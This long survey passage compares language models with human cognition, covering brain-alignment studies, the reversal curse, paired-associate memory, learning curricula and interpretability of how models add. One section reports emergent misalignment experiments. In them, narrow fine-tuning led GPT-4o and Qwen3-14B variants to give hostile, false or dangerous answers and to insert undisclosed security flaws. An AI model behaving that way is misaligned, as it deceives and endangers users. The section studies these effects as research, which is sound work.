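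Across all pairs, every method had a positive correlation with the brain's language network. Within groups, the results were very different:

| How the method represents a sentence | Correlation within groups |
|---|---|
| Average of the word meanings, ignoring order | −0.204 |
| Transformers (average of five) | −0.045 |
| Graph of the relations between words | 0.047 |
| Word meanings sorted by role, such as agent and place | 0.070 |

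The negative correlations come largely from the swapped sentences. Averaging the words gives "The director brought the cameraman to the equipment" the same representation as the original, but people's brain activity differs between the two. Transformers separate such sentences better than averaging does, but not enough to match the brain.

The conclusion that transformers represent sentence meaning differently from the brain needs qualification. The highest correlation was only 0.070, and the method that achieved it used GPT-4, itself a transformer, to label each word's role. Transformers can therefore work out who did what to whom. Fodor and colleagues accept this, but they claim that this structure has too little weight in a transformer's representation of the whole sentence.

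A separate group of 502 people rated how similar the sentences were in meaning. Within groups, the transformers' similarities correlated with these ratings at 0.661, and ratings that GPT-4 gave when asked directly correlated at 0.838. But the human ratings had almost no correlation with the brain data, so a transformer can fit the brain data poorly and still agree closely with people's own judgements. The researchers suggest that comparing two sentences side by side is a different task from reading one at a time. That may be right, but it leaves some doubt about whether the brain measure reflects what people take a sentence to mean.

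### Brain-like heads and the heads that do the work

A model may not depend on the parts of it that match the brain. Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* by removing attention heads from 17 models with 3 to 72 billion weights.

The task was to complete patterns rather than read prose. People saw seven icons in a pattern such as AAABAAA and had to work out the eighth, in this case B. Electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity while a camera tracked their eyes. Models received the same patterns written as words or symbols, such as "hat hat hat risk hat hat hat", where the answer is "risk".

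The researchers gave each head a brain score, which measured how well the similarity between its outputs for different patterns matched the similarity between human brain signals for the same patterns. They also measured how much each head contributed to the right answer by scrambling the pattern in a prompt, replacing the head's output with its output from intact prompts, and checking how much the probability of the right answer rose. For most of the models, they used a faster approximation of this test.

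The two scores were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.017. The researchers then removed heads from highest to lowest on each score and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing the same number of heads at random.

| Heads removed first | Largest loss beyond random removal | Share of heads removed by then |
|---|---|---|
| Most important for the right answer | 42.6 points | 12.5% |
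| Best at representing the abstract pattern | 20.7 points | 19.5% |
| Most like the brain signal | 12.8 points | 24.5% |

The brain-like heads contributed somewhat, since removing them did more damage than removing random heads in 15 of the 17 models. But the models depended much more on other heads. In Llama-3.1-70B, removing the 125 most important heads, about 2% of the total, lowered accuracy from 71.5% to below the 25% expected from guessing, while removing the most brain-like heads did about as much damage as removing random ones.

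Noise could partly explain why the relationship is weak. Each brain score rests on only 28 comparisons, one for each pair of the eight kinds of pattern. With so few comparisons, some of Llama-3.1-70B's 5,120 heads will score highly by luck. A more detailed brain measure might pick out heads that matter more.

Many of the most brain-like heads fell into two types. Repetition heads attend to elements that recur, such as the As in AAABAAA, and removing them lowered accuracy moderately. Novelty heads attend to the element that appears only once, the B. Their attention shifted across patterns in much the same way as people's gaze, but removing them generally lowered accuracy less than removing random heads. In Llama-3.1-70B, accuracy was still 63.5% after the researchers removed 800 novelty heads, while removing 800 random heads typically brought it below 50%.

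## New facts: where models generalise less than people, and more

Developers can add facts to a language model after pretraining by fine-tuning it on sentences that state them, but the model often can't use these facts as flexibly as a person can. For example, a person who remembers the invented fact "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*" can say both what Barrington directed and who directed *A Journey Through Time*. A model that learned it only from sentences in this order can usually answer just the first question. In other cases, models generalise more than people do, and fine-tuning on one narrow subject changes their answers on many others.

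### The reversal curse

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named the first problem, which is that a model trained on "A is B" does not automatically learn "B is A". They used GPT-4 to invent people and descriptions, so that the facts could not already be in any model's training data. Thirty facts had the name first and thirty had the description first. Thirty more appeared in both orders, in separate documents, to give the models examples of reversible facts. They worded each fact 30 ways in each order it appeared in, for a total of 3,600 training sentences.

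They fine-tuned GPT-3 on these sentences and tested it with new wordings. The largest version, with 175 billion weights, gave these results:

| Order in training | Correct when the question keeps that order | Correct when the question reverses it |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is partly due to the scoring, because answers had to match exactly and a description is harder to match than a name.

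A model might have learned something about the reverse direction that was too weak to change its answer. The researchers therefore compared the probability of the correct name, given the description, with that of a random name from the training set. They found no reliable difference in any of the twelve fine-tuned models they tested, which came in four sizes. Using a larger dataset, different training settings or a Llama model didn't help.

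They also asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It could do so for 79% of the requests, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When given the parent and asked for the child, it succeeded for only 33% of the pairs, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but not Tom Cruise as her son.

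This second result is more tentative because Berglund and colleagues didn't know what was in GPT-4's training data, and OpenAI may have trained the model to withhold information about private individuals. But Llama models without such training also named parents much more reliably than children. Grosse and colleagues estimated how much individual training examples affect a model's output. In models with up to 52 billion weights, examples that put A before B had far more influence on predicting B from A than examples that put B before A. Their result suggests that the effect also arises in pretraining.

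### Why an update works in one direction

The loss for the invented sentence is the total surprisal of its tokens, which splits into two parts:

loss = −log₂ P(Daphne Barrington) − log₂ P(is the director of ... | Daphne Barrington)

The second term falls as the model learns the fact. Neither term includes the probability of the name given the description, because the name comes before the description. Training lowers only this loss, so any effect on how the model completes "The director of *A Journey Through Time* is ..." is a side effect.

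For someone reasoning about people rather than predicting sentences, the two directions are connected by Bayes' rule. Suppose that any of 1,000 people could be the director, and that the probability of this description is 1/1,000 for each of them. New evidence raises it to 1/2 for Barrington and leaves the others unchanged. If the people were equally likely to come up in the first place, then

P(Barrington | director) = (1/2) ÷ (1/2 + 999/1,000) ≈ 1/3

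The probability of the name has risen from 1/1,000 to about a third without any separate lesson in the reverse direction.

A language model can avoid this consequence without contradicting itself, because it assigns probabilities to strings, and the sentence and its reverse are different strings. However, Berglund and colleagues point out that people often state the same fact in both orders, so a sentence in one order makes its reverse more likely to appear. The pretraining data contain this regularity, but the fine-tuned models did not apply it to their new facts.

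Why that happens inside the model is less certain. Berglund and colleagues suggest that an update may put information about B into the model's representation of A without putting information about A into its representation of B. A matrix memory, which psychologists have used to model human recall, shows how this can work. Let the list of numbers **a** stand for the name and **b** for the description, both with length 1 and no overlap. The memory stores the link as a grid of numbers:

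W = **b** **a**ᵀ

Multiplying W by **a** gives **b**, because **a**ᵀ**a** is 1. Multiplying W by **b** gives zero, because **a**ᵀ**b** is 0. The memory can therefore produce the description from the name but nothing from the description. It needs a second link, **a** **b**ᵀ, to work in both directions.

A transformer can learn to reverse facts in the right conditions. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, trained small transformers in which each person or relation was a single symbol with its own learned list of numbers. The models saw some facts in both directions and others in only one. On the missing directions, they scored between 0.81 and 0.98, where always ranking the right answer first would score 1 and always ranking it second would score 0.5. When the researchers then gave each person a two-token name, like a first name and a surname, and trained the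 models to predict tokens in the ordinary way, accuracy on reversals was 0.0%.

Wang and Sun offer two reasons. A transformer represents a person it is reading about in its lower layers and a person it is about to name in its upper layers, and may not connect the two. They call the other problem entanglement. People with similar names activate some of the same units, so an update about one person also changes the model's representation of the other. For two people with representations *x* and *y*, one step of training changes *x* by

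Δx = −η‖α‖² gₓ − η(α·β) g_y

Here η is the step size, α and β are the activities of the units that produce *x* and *y*, and gₓ and g_y are the directions in which changing each representation would raise the loss. The second term is the interference, which disappears only if α·β, the overlap between the two patterns of activity, is zero.

The researchers tested both ideas by changing the model's design. When the model predicted its own internal representation of the next person, instead of that person's name, it reversed many facts correctly. It did worse when more people shared part of a name, as the entanglement account predicts. These results are good evidence that these problems can block reversal, but the design worked only because the researchers already knew where in the network each person's representation would be.

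### The same fact in the prompt

Models have little trouble reversing a fact that is in their prompt. When Berglund and colleagues gave GPT-3 each statement in its prompt, with three worked examples, accuracy was between 97% and 100% for every model size in both directions.

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, made a more even comparison using the same invented celebrities. They either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on the whole dataset or put all of it in the prompt, then compared the probabilities the model gave to the correct name and three wrong ones. Accuracy on reversals was almost perfect with the facts in the prompt, but near zero after fine-tuning, well below the 25% expected from guessing. Whatever the question, the fine-tuned model always favoured names that had come at the end of its training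 sentences, and the correct name was never one of these.

The gap was smaller for other material. With statements about invented things, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", prompting still gave better results than fine-tuning. The researchers also built a large set of connected facts from 110 real categories of animals and objects, replacing the words with nonsense. After fine-tuning on these, the model reversed relations more often than chance. They suggest that related facts give the model another way to infer the reversed relation. For example, a model that has learned "birds include eagles" may also have learned that eagles have wings, which helps it connect eagles with birds.

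The two ways of learning can also be combined. Lampinen and colleagues gave a model the facts in its prompt, had it write out reversals and other inferences, and added these to the fine-tuning data. For the invented celebrities, the resulting model did about as well as one with the facts in its prompt. The added sentences only spelled out what the original ones implied, with no new facts from an outside source.

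Some of the missing knowledge also appears when the question lists possible answers. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned six chat models on the invented celebrities and asked for each name in two ways. The ranges below cover the six models. Guessing among the four options would be correct 25% of the time.

| Order in training | Open question: "Who is the director of ...?" | Same question with four names to choose from |
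|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 0.3–3.9% | 64.8–78.3% |
| Description, then name | 84.6–94.2% | 22.3–31.4% |

The second row is odd because these models could produce the name unaided but did little better than guessing when it was one of four options. Lin and colleagues attribute this to a tendency to start from names when recalling facts. When they told four of the models to write down the relevant fact before choosing, the recalled fact usually had a name as its subject. A model that has learned to go from name to description can check each option this way, but one that has only learned to go from description to name can't. Having seen a name and description together can't alone explain the results, since both kinds of training sentence contain both.

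So in the first row the model has stored something it can use to answer the reversed question, but it can't produce the name without help. A system that lists plausible candidates before answering might get around the problem in the same way, at least when the list includes the right one.

### One stored fact or two

Changing the training objective can also make a model answer in both directions. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, asked whether such a model stores the fact once for both directions or separately for each.

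They compared two objectives. The first hides tokens at random and trains the model to fill them in from the words on both sides. The second keeps the usual left-to-right prediction but precedes each complete sentence with a copy that has gaps. With either objective, the model sometimes has to predict "Daphne Barrington" when the description is already in its input. On the invented celebrities, the first method reached 86.4% on reversals and the second 45.0%, while ordinary next-token training stayed near zero. These figures aren't a fair comparison of the methods, because the first used BERT-Large and the second used Gemma-3 4B, a newer and larger model.

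When the researchers never hid the name, accuracy on reversals fell to 0% with both methods. The model had seen the name and description together just as often, but had never been trained to produce the name from the description.

Coda-Forno and colleagues then looked at each model's internal activity just before its answer. The activity for a fact was far from the activity for its reverse. They also trained a probe to tell, from the difference in activity between two statements, whether they were a fact and its reverse or two separate facts. In the left-to-right model, the probe couldn't distinguish reversals from pairs of unrelated facts. In the other model, it mostly confused reversals with pairs of facts about the same person. They conclude that both models probably stored a fact and its reverse as two entries.

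This fits the finding that each direction needs separate practice, but the internal evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers measured activity just before the model answered, and the two questions have different answers, so the activity would have to differ somewhat even if both answers came from one stored fact. The paper also acknowledges that the probe could detect only simple, linear relations.

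These experiments show that the basic failure persists in models newer than GPT-3 and GPT-4. In 2026, Gemma-3 4B still scored close to zero on reversed facts after ordinary training on them in one order. However, it is a small model, and its score doesn't measure how often the largest current models fail on real facts. Users are less likely to notice the problem with well-known facts, which appear online in both orders. Web search also helps because it puts the relevant text into the chatbot's prompt, where the model can easily reverse the fact.

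### How well people recall pairs backwards

Psychologists have studied a similar question in people for over a century. In a paired-associate experiment, people study random pairs of words, such as "lamp" and "river". The experimenter then gives the first word and asks for the second (forward recall), or gives the second and asks for the first (backward recall).

Kahana (2002) reviews this work in *Associative symmetry and memory theory*. For the first half of the twentieth century, most researchers thought learning linked a stimulus to a response, and expected forward recall to be better than backward recall. In 1962 Solomon Asch and Sheldon Ebenholtz argued that experiments had found this because of how people practised. Participants repeatedly saw the first word of each pair and had to produce the second, so the second words came to mind more easily. Asch and Ebenholtz thought the association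 itself had no direction, and either word could bring back the whole pair.

The fine-tuned Gemini model that favoured the names it had practised producing showed an extreme version of the same bias. In people, the bias mostly disappears when the procedure changes. When Bennet Murdock had people study short lists of word pairs without this practice, they recalled the pairs nearly equally well forward and backward, after one, two or three presentations and at different delays.

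Equal averages don't prove that each pair is a single unit. Someone who recalls ten of twenty pairs in each direction might recall the same ten both times or two different sets. In the matrix memory, a pair acts as a single unit if the strengths of its two links, **b** **a**ᵀ and **a** **b**ᵀ, rise and fall together. Kahana tested each pair twice, since success in one direction should predict success in the other if a pair is one unit, but not if the links are independent. He found a correlation close to 1 between forward and backward recall, about as high as between two tests in the same direction.

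Aenugu and Huber point out that some of this agreement could arise even if the two directions are stored separately, because people with good memories tend to pass both tests, as do people tested on easy pairs. But Rizzuto and Kahana's network model, in *An Autoassociative Neural Network Model of Paired-Associate Learning*, fitted human recall significantly better when the strengths of the two directions were highly correlated.

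People do have trouble going backwards with other material. After recalling a word from a list, they are about twice as likely to continue with the word that followed it as with the one before. Kahana and Caplan (2002), in *Associative asymmetry in probed recall of series lists*, found better recall forwards than backwards even for groups of three words. Extended practice in one direction can also leave people slower in the other. In a 1970 experiment by Nancy Waugh, people got faster over the first few of 15 rounds of forward tests, but slowed almost to their original speed when the direction was reversed. Most people also recite the alphabet more slowly backwards.

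Pairs of related words may be another exception. *The effect of semantic relatedness on associative asymmetry in memory* reports that forward and backward associations between related words could be changed separately. Participants studied 30 related and 30 unrelated pairs and took up to eight rounds of recall tests. The Psychonomic Society's *Why we don't serve "cheese and macaroni"* describes the two associations as separate connections that practice can strengthen to different degrees. This resembles the "two entries" account of models, though the related words were already associated before the experiment.

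None of these effects is as complete as the reversal curse. Berglund and colleagues say they know of no human ordering effect as stark as theirs, and the paired-associate results support them. But people in these experiments studied familiar words and usually took the test soon afterwards, while the fine-tuned models had to rely on changes to their weights. Models also reverse facts easily when the text is in their context. The closest human match to fine-tuning may be practising a sequence many times in one order, as with the alphabet, and people find such sequences the hardest to reverse. A fairer test would be to teach people Berglund's invented facts in one order over many days, then ask for them in reverse much later.

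People may also be unusual among animals in this respect. Berglund and colleagues cite research in which other primates often failed to reverse what they had learned in one temporal order. So the human ability may not come simply from having a brain rather than an artificial network.

### Blocked and interleaved practice

The difference between learning from a prompt and learning through weight changes resembles an old distinction in psychology. People can work out a rule from a few examples, or improve slowly through trial and error when no simple rule is available. Many psychologists attribute these abilities to two separate learning systems.

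The order of practice affects them differently. Suppose someone is learning to sort lines into two categories. Blocked practice shows all the examples of one category and then all of the other, while interleaved practice mixes them. In human experiments, blocked practice works better when a simple rule separates the categories, such as whether a line is short or long. Interleaved practice works better when the boundary depends on a combination of length and angle that is hard to put into words.

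Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2024), in *Curriculum Effects and Compositionality Emerge with In-Context Learning in Neural Networks*, asked whether a single network could show both effects. They used 64 artificial items, one for each combination of two features with eight possible values each. The network learned from 32 of them and was tested on the rest.

A network that could learn only by changing its weights did better with interleaved practice under both kinds of boundary. In blocked practice, learning the second category overwrote much of what it had learned about the first, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The researchers then trained another network on many different sorting tasks, until it could learn a new task from examples in its input, with its weights frozen. This network did better on simple rules, and better when the examples were blocked.

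Finally, they let the second network learn in both ways at once. Like people, it now learned better from blocked practice when the task followed a simple rule and from interleaved practice when it didn't. When the network worked out the rule from its input, it made few errors, so training hardly changed its weights. When it couldn't, the larger errors led to larger weight changes, and blocked practice again caused forgetting. Russin and colleagues compare this to experiments in which relying on working memory helps people learn a task quickly but makes what they learn less durable.

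The result shows that one network can behave as if it had two learning systems, which weakens the argument that people must have two. It is weaker evidence about how people came to learn better from blocked examples. The researchers had first trained the network on tasks that were blocked and followed simple rules, and they say it learned better from blocked examples because of those tasks. However, they also report a blocking advantage in existing large language models on a different task, in which a learner sees where some coloured animals belong on a grid and must work out where a new combination belongs. For example, the learner must work out the place of a blue alligator from the places of a blue elephant and a red alligator.

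The analogy suggests why people rarely suffer from the reversal curse. Someone who has just heard that Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time* can work out the reverse while the sentence is still in mind, and then remember both. Lampinen's method of writing out inferences and training on them does something similar for a model. But the experiments by Russin and colleagues were about categories and locations, so this remains a hypothesis for facts.

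### Narrow training with broad effects

The effects of fine-tuning can also spread much further than the examples seem to justify. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user. The model also began to give harmful or hostile answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. On a selected set of questions, it did so about a fifth of the time, while the original model never did. They called this emergent misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developers intend.

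In control experiments, fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect. Neither did fine-tuning on the same flawed code when the user in the examples had asked for it for a security class. So the flawed code alone was not enough to make the model hostile, and the effect also depended on what the examples implied about why the assistant was writing it.

In December 2025, Betley and colleagues reported similar effects, which they called "weird generalization". In one experiment, they fine-tuned a model to use outdated names for birds, and it then answered unrelated questions as if it were still the nineteenth century.

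*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) describes three models made with similar methods from Qwen3-14B, a much smaller open model:

| What the training examples contained | What the model also did |
|---|---|
| Confident false answers to trivia questions, such as "Paris" for the capital of Latvia | Gave false or made-up answers to direct questions of any kind, when it had certain standing instructions |
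| Recipes in which about 30% of the fish dishes, but no others, had a poisonous ingredient | Gave dangerous advice beyond recipes when the prompt mentioned the sea |
| Numbers matched with cities, such as 91 with "Danzig" | Brought up German nationalism and the history of the German Empire and the Nazis |

The researchers checked that each model showed its broad behaviour before using it in their experiments.

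The earlier "dax" example suggests one explanation. False answers to trivia questions fit both the rule "answer trivia questions falsely" and the broader rule "answer questions falsely". If the training data contain no honest answers to other questions, nothing in them favours the narrower rule. The training data with the fish recipes include counterexamples, because the other recipes are harmless. These show that not every dish should be poisoned, but not whether the harm should be limited to fish recipes or extend to anything connected with the sea. In the third case, the training examples contained no nationalist text, so the link must come from pretraining, where a city name like "Danzig" (now Gdańsk) often appears in writing about German history.

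This could also explain why the same training procedure generalises so little for Barrington. One general shift towards falsehood lowers the loss on every trivia example and also affects other questions. But learning about Barrington requires linking one particular name to one description, which doesn't help with the other 29 people described in the same order. None of these experiments tests this explanation directly, and it doesn't account for why models also pick up traits from data that seem unrelated to those traits.

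Human memory experiments test whether someone remembers a pair of words, not whether studying it changes their behaviour elsewhere, so they can't show whether people would generalise in the same way. A closer comparison would reward people for giving false trivia answers and later check whether they were less honest about something else. But volunteers would know that an experimenter had asked for the false answers. That would make the study more like Betley's security-class control, in which the model did not become broadly misaligned. A person might well become less honest after months in a job that required lying to customers, but memorising which number goes with Danzig seems less likely to turn someone into a German nationalist.

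## Addition: what interpretability finds inside a model

Schools teach children to add long numbers one column at a time. To add 36 and 59, a child starts on the right, adds 6 and 9 to get 15, writes the 5 and carries the 1. The next column is 3 + 5 + 1 = 9, so the answer is 95. If *r* is the sum of the digits in a column and *c* is the carry from the column to its right, the rule is:

digit to write = the remainder of (r + c) ÷ 10

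new carry = 1 if r + c is 10 or more, otherwise 0

A child who knows the sums of single digits can add numbers of any length by working column by column and carrying. A language model sees many sums in its training text, but pretraining rewards it only for predicting the right answer, regardless of the method it uses. Addition is one of the easier tasks to study inside a model because researchers can run every sum of two small numbers through it and record its activity each time.

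### Adding by turning a dial

The most complete description of addition inside a model is of a tiny network trained only to add. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. This means the count starts again at zero when it reaches 113, much as a clock starts again at 12, so 100 + 20 comes to 7. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible problems.

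The model learned to treat numbers as angles. The same idea with ten positions instead of 113 gives the last digit of an ordinary sum. If the digits 0 to 9 are spaced evenly around a dial, 6 is 6/10 of a turn and 9 is 9/10, which add up to 1.5 turns. The full turn returns to 0, and the remaining half turn ends at 5. Half a turn alone would end at the same place, so the dial gives the last digit but not the carry.

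The network stores each angle as two numbers, its cosine and its sine, and combines them using the standard identities:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

The model then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the difference between that answer's angle and the angle of the sum. For the correct answer the difference is zero, so it gets the highest score, 1.

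One dial isn't enough, because some wrong answers land close to the right one. The network used five, on which the number *n* sits at 14*n*/113, 35*n*/113, 41*n*/113, 42*n*/113 and 52*n*/113 of a turn. An answer that is 8 too high is off by only 1/113 of a turn on the first dial, where it scores 0.998, but by nearly half a turn on the second, where it scores −0.990. If the five dials counted equally, this answer would total about 1.4, compared with 5 for the right one.

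The causal evidence is unusually strong. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's output raised the loss sharply. Removing everything except those five lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest of the output had been slightly harmful. The formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) confirmed the basic result in other small models that add and subtract, where five frequencies were both necessary and sufficient to preserve performance.

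At first, the network memorised the training problems and failed on new ones. It got nearly all the new ones right only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Nanda and colleagues found that the dials had formed gradually before that jump. Training included weight decay, which steadily pushes a network towards smaller weights. This eventually removed the memorised answers, because the dials could do the same job with smaller weights. With small sums, children usually go the other way, from counting to remembering the answers.

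### Two methods for one task

A network can add correctly without using this method. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add modulo 59. Besides the method described above, which they called the Clock, they found a second one, which they called the Pizza.

The Clock and Pizza methods both place the numbers on a circle. The Clock adds the two numbers' angles, while the Pizza finds the midpoint between their positions. On a 12-hour clock, all pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the line identifies the answer. The Pizza fails when the two numbers are directly opposite each other. The pairs 1 and 7, 2 and 8, and 3 and 9 all have their midpoint at the centre, although their sums are different. Using several circles with the numbers in different orders can compensate for the failures of each one. With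 one circle, a Pizza network got 32.8% of sums right, and with three it got 91.4%.

This network's attention was held constant, so it could not use attention to multiply the two inputs together, which the Clock requires. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its outputs, and the Clock formula about 75%. A standard transformer trained on the same task behaved as the Clock predicts. Small changes to a network's width or to the strength of its attention could switch it from one method to the other, and some networks used neither.

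So even two neural networks trained on the same data can reach the same answers by different methods, like the two Fibonacci programs. But how different the methods are depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the circuits all carry out one abstract algorithm.

Researchers can also miss a network's method because they have put the numbers in the wrong order. Earlier work had found no small set of frequencies in networks that multiply. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to how researchers had labelled the numbers. If each number is labelled with the exponent that produces it from a fixed base, multiplying two numbers means adding their labels, as in 2² × 2³ = 2⁵. With these labels, researchers can see that the network also multiplies by turning dials.

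### Numbers on a helix

Language models learn addition from ordinary text. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) looked for circular representations of numbers in three models. They gave each model all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. Llama 3.1-8B got 98.0% right, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia-6.9B 77.2%.

They found that the models represent a number roughly as a point on a helix, a coil like a spring. The position along the coil gives the number's size, and the angle around it gives a remainder. The models' helix has four angles at once, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. For 36 + 59, they work like this:

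| Repeats every | 36, in turns | 59, in turns | Sum without whole turns | What it implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | The answer is odd |
| 5 | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 6/10 | 9/10 | 5/10 | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 36/100 | 59/100 | 95/100 | Its last two digits are 95 |

Adding with these dials doesn't require a separate carry. The last row would be enough if the model could read that dial exactly, but neighbouring numbers on it are less than 4 degrees apart. They are on opposite sides of the dial that repeats every 2, so the faster dials can correct small errors on the slowest one.

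To test whether the models use the helix, the researchers gave a model a sum with the wrong first number. They then replaced the model's activity at that number with other values and measured how much this raised the right answer's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. In GPT-J, inserting the activity from the correct sum raised the logit by 8.34. Inserting only the nine numbers that define the helix raised it by 7.21, or 86% as much. A different curve, also defined by nine numbers, raised it by 3.09.

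In GPT-J, a few attention heads copy both numbers' helices to the last position in the prompt. Groups of neurons in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and later layers turn that helix into an answer. Formulas based on the helix recovered about 75% of the performance of the neurons they replaced.

That leaves a quarter unexplained. The researchers could not find the model carrying out the trigonometric identities, the central step of the Clock, so they infer the Clock from inputs and outputs. They found that the helix for the sum mattered less in Llama, the most accurate of the three models, and accept that the Clock may be only one of several methods a model uses.

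An earlier paper, *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, also found periodic number representations. It reports that attention layers mainly compute remainders, such as whether the answer is odd, while neuron layers mainly estimate the answer's size. In GPT-J, however, the neuron layers seem to do most of both. The earlier paper mostly studied a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on addition, which may explain the difference.

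### A bag of heuristics

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examines two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with two versions of Llama 3. It argues that language models have no real algorithm for arithmetic and instead add, subtract, multiply and divide with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules that each push the answer in a plausible direction.

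Each rule corresponds to one or more neurons. For 226 − 68, one neuron in Llama 3-8B is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of all numbers in that range. Others respond to an even first number or a particular last digit. No single neuron identifies 158 as the answer, but 158 is the number whose score most of them raise.

The researchers first found the parts of the model that matter for arithmetic. When they replaced the activity of everything else with its average, the model kept 96% of its performance, measured by the score it gave the right answer. Within these parts, about 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5% of the total, were enough. An automatic procedure matched 91% of these neurons to at least one kind of rule.

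They then switched off the neurons for one kind of rule at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on sums that the rule applied to, and by less on other sums. The drop is only partial because the remaining rules still support the right answer. In Pythia, switching off 25 of the neurons relevant to a sum in each layer brought accuracy close to zero, both early and late in training. They found no sign that the rules had replaced an older method.

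The researchers found slightly more relevant neurons for the sums that Llama got wrong than for those it got right, so a lack of applicable rules doesn't seem to explain the errors. On the sums it got wrong, the relevant neurons gave the right answer less support in total.

The experiments are good evidence that the model uses these neurons to compute its answers. Whether the neurons amount to an algorithm depends partly on how "algorithm" is defined. A neuron that responds to even numbers is also responding to a feature that repeats every two numbers, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the important neurons in GPT-J followed the same four periods as the helix. The helix may describe the neurons' input, and the bag of heuristics may describe what each neuron does with it. Nikankin and colleagues accept that periodic features are part of the mechanism but think it also includes many other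 kinds of features.

The school method works for numbers of any length. Both studies used numbers small enough to be single tokens, and neither a helix with these four periods nor a set of rules about ranges up to 1,000 would extend by itself to twenty-digit numbers. Neither study therefore describes a method as general as the school method. Nikankin and colleagues add that models that read each digit as a separate token might work differently.

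### 36 + 59 in a commercial model

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, which the company released in 2024. They trained a second network to imitate the model's neurons using 30 million "features", which are easier to interpret. They then traced which features led to an answer.

Researchers found that the model computes 36 + 59 along two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer, with features for "a number near 36" and "a number near 60" leading to one for "the sum is near 92". The other works out the last digit, with a feature for "something ending in 6 plus something ending in 9" leading to one for "the sum ends in 5". The last step combines the two results to give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

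This explains how a model can add without carrying. In the school method, the carry makes the tens digit 9 instead of 8. The model's rough estimate already includes the carried ten, and only has to be right to within about 5.

The researchers tested the last-digit path on a sum implicit in a citation. The journal *Polymer* numbers its volumes by year, so volume 36 appeared in 1995, which is 1959 + 36. When the model predicted that date, the same "6 plus 9" feature was active. The researchers replaced it with a "9 plus 9" feature, and the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the feature supplies the last digit. In another Anthropic experiment, on 36 + 59, suppressing the features for "ends in 6" changed the answer to 98, which still has the correct tens digit. Suppressing "ends in 9" produced 91, which is harder to explain.

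The feature was also active in tables of astronomical measurements, whenever adding a 6 and a 9 would help predict the next number. People generally learn addition as a separate skill and then apply it to dates and tables. A language model is trained to predict all of these as text, and seems to have learned what they have in common.

This study gives less information than the other two about how much of the behaviour it explains, and no overall percentage for addition. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the examples they publish are successes. They also warn that the imitation network is imperfect, so the traced paths are hypotheses until an intervention on the real model supports them.

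### Where newer work finds carries

Later research makes models' addition look a little more like school arithmetic. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports causal evidence that separate groups of neurons produce the digits in different positions, with one group for the units and another for the tens. This held across many models, including some that process an entire number as one token. *Modular Arithmetic* argues that models therefore have more structure than a bag of heuristics.

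A model's internal states also contain information about the carry. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) found that when a model adds several numbers, these states form a cluster for each answer digit, and each cluster is layered by the incoming carry. Errors were common when a state fell between clusters. But a model that only estimated the size of the sum might also have such layers, so they don't show that the model carries as a child does.

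Transformers can learn to carry if training requires it. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained a small transformer to add six-digit numbers accurately and worked out its algorithm. They then copied its weights into a larger network, which reused them when it learned to subtract. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026), a small transformer learned to multiply with a space before each digit of the answer, and represented the incoming carry at that space. The paper suggests that large language models lack a systematic carry because their training data never required them to learn one.

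The way software splits numbers into tokens also affects whether a model develops dials. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) trained models on addition from scratch. When the answer took several three-digit tokens, each token was a sum modulo 1,000, and the models developed dials. When the answer fitted into one token, whether dials appeared depended on the procedure for updating the weights. People can see the separate digits of a number of any length, so they don't face this difference.

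A small network trained on clock hours would probably learn a representation that repeats every 12 or 24 hours. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1-8B instead adds in base 10 and then converts the result. To find the month six months after August, it would compute 8 + 6 = 14 and then convert 14 to February. The paper traces the addition to 28 neurons that the model also uses for hours and days. A pretrained model can thus fail to use the obvious pattern in a task because it already has a mechanism that works.

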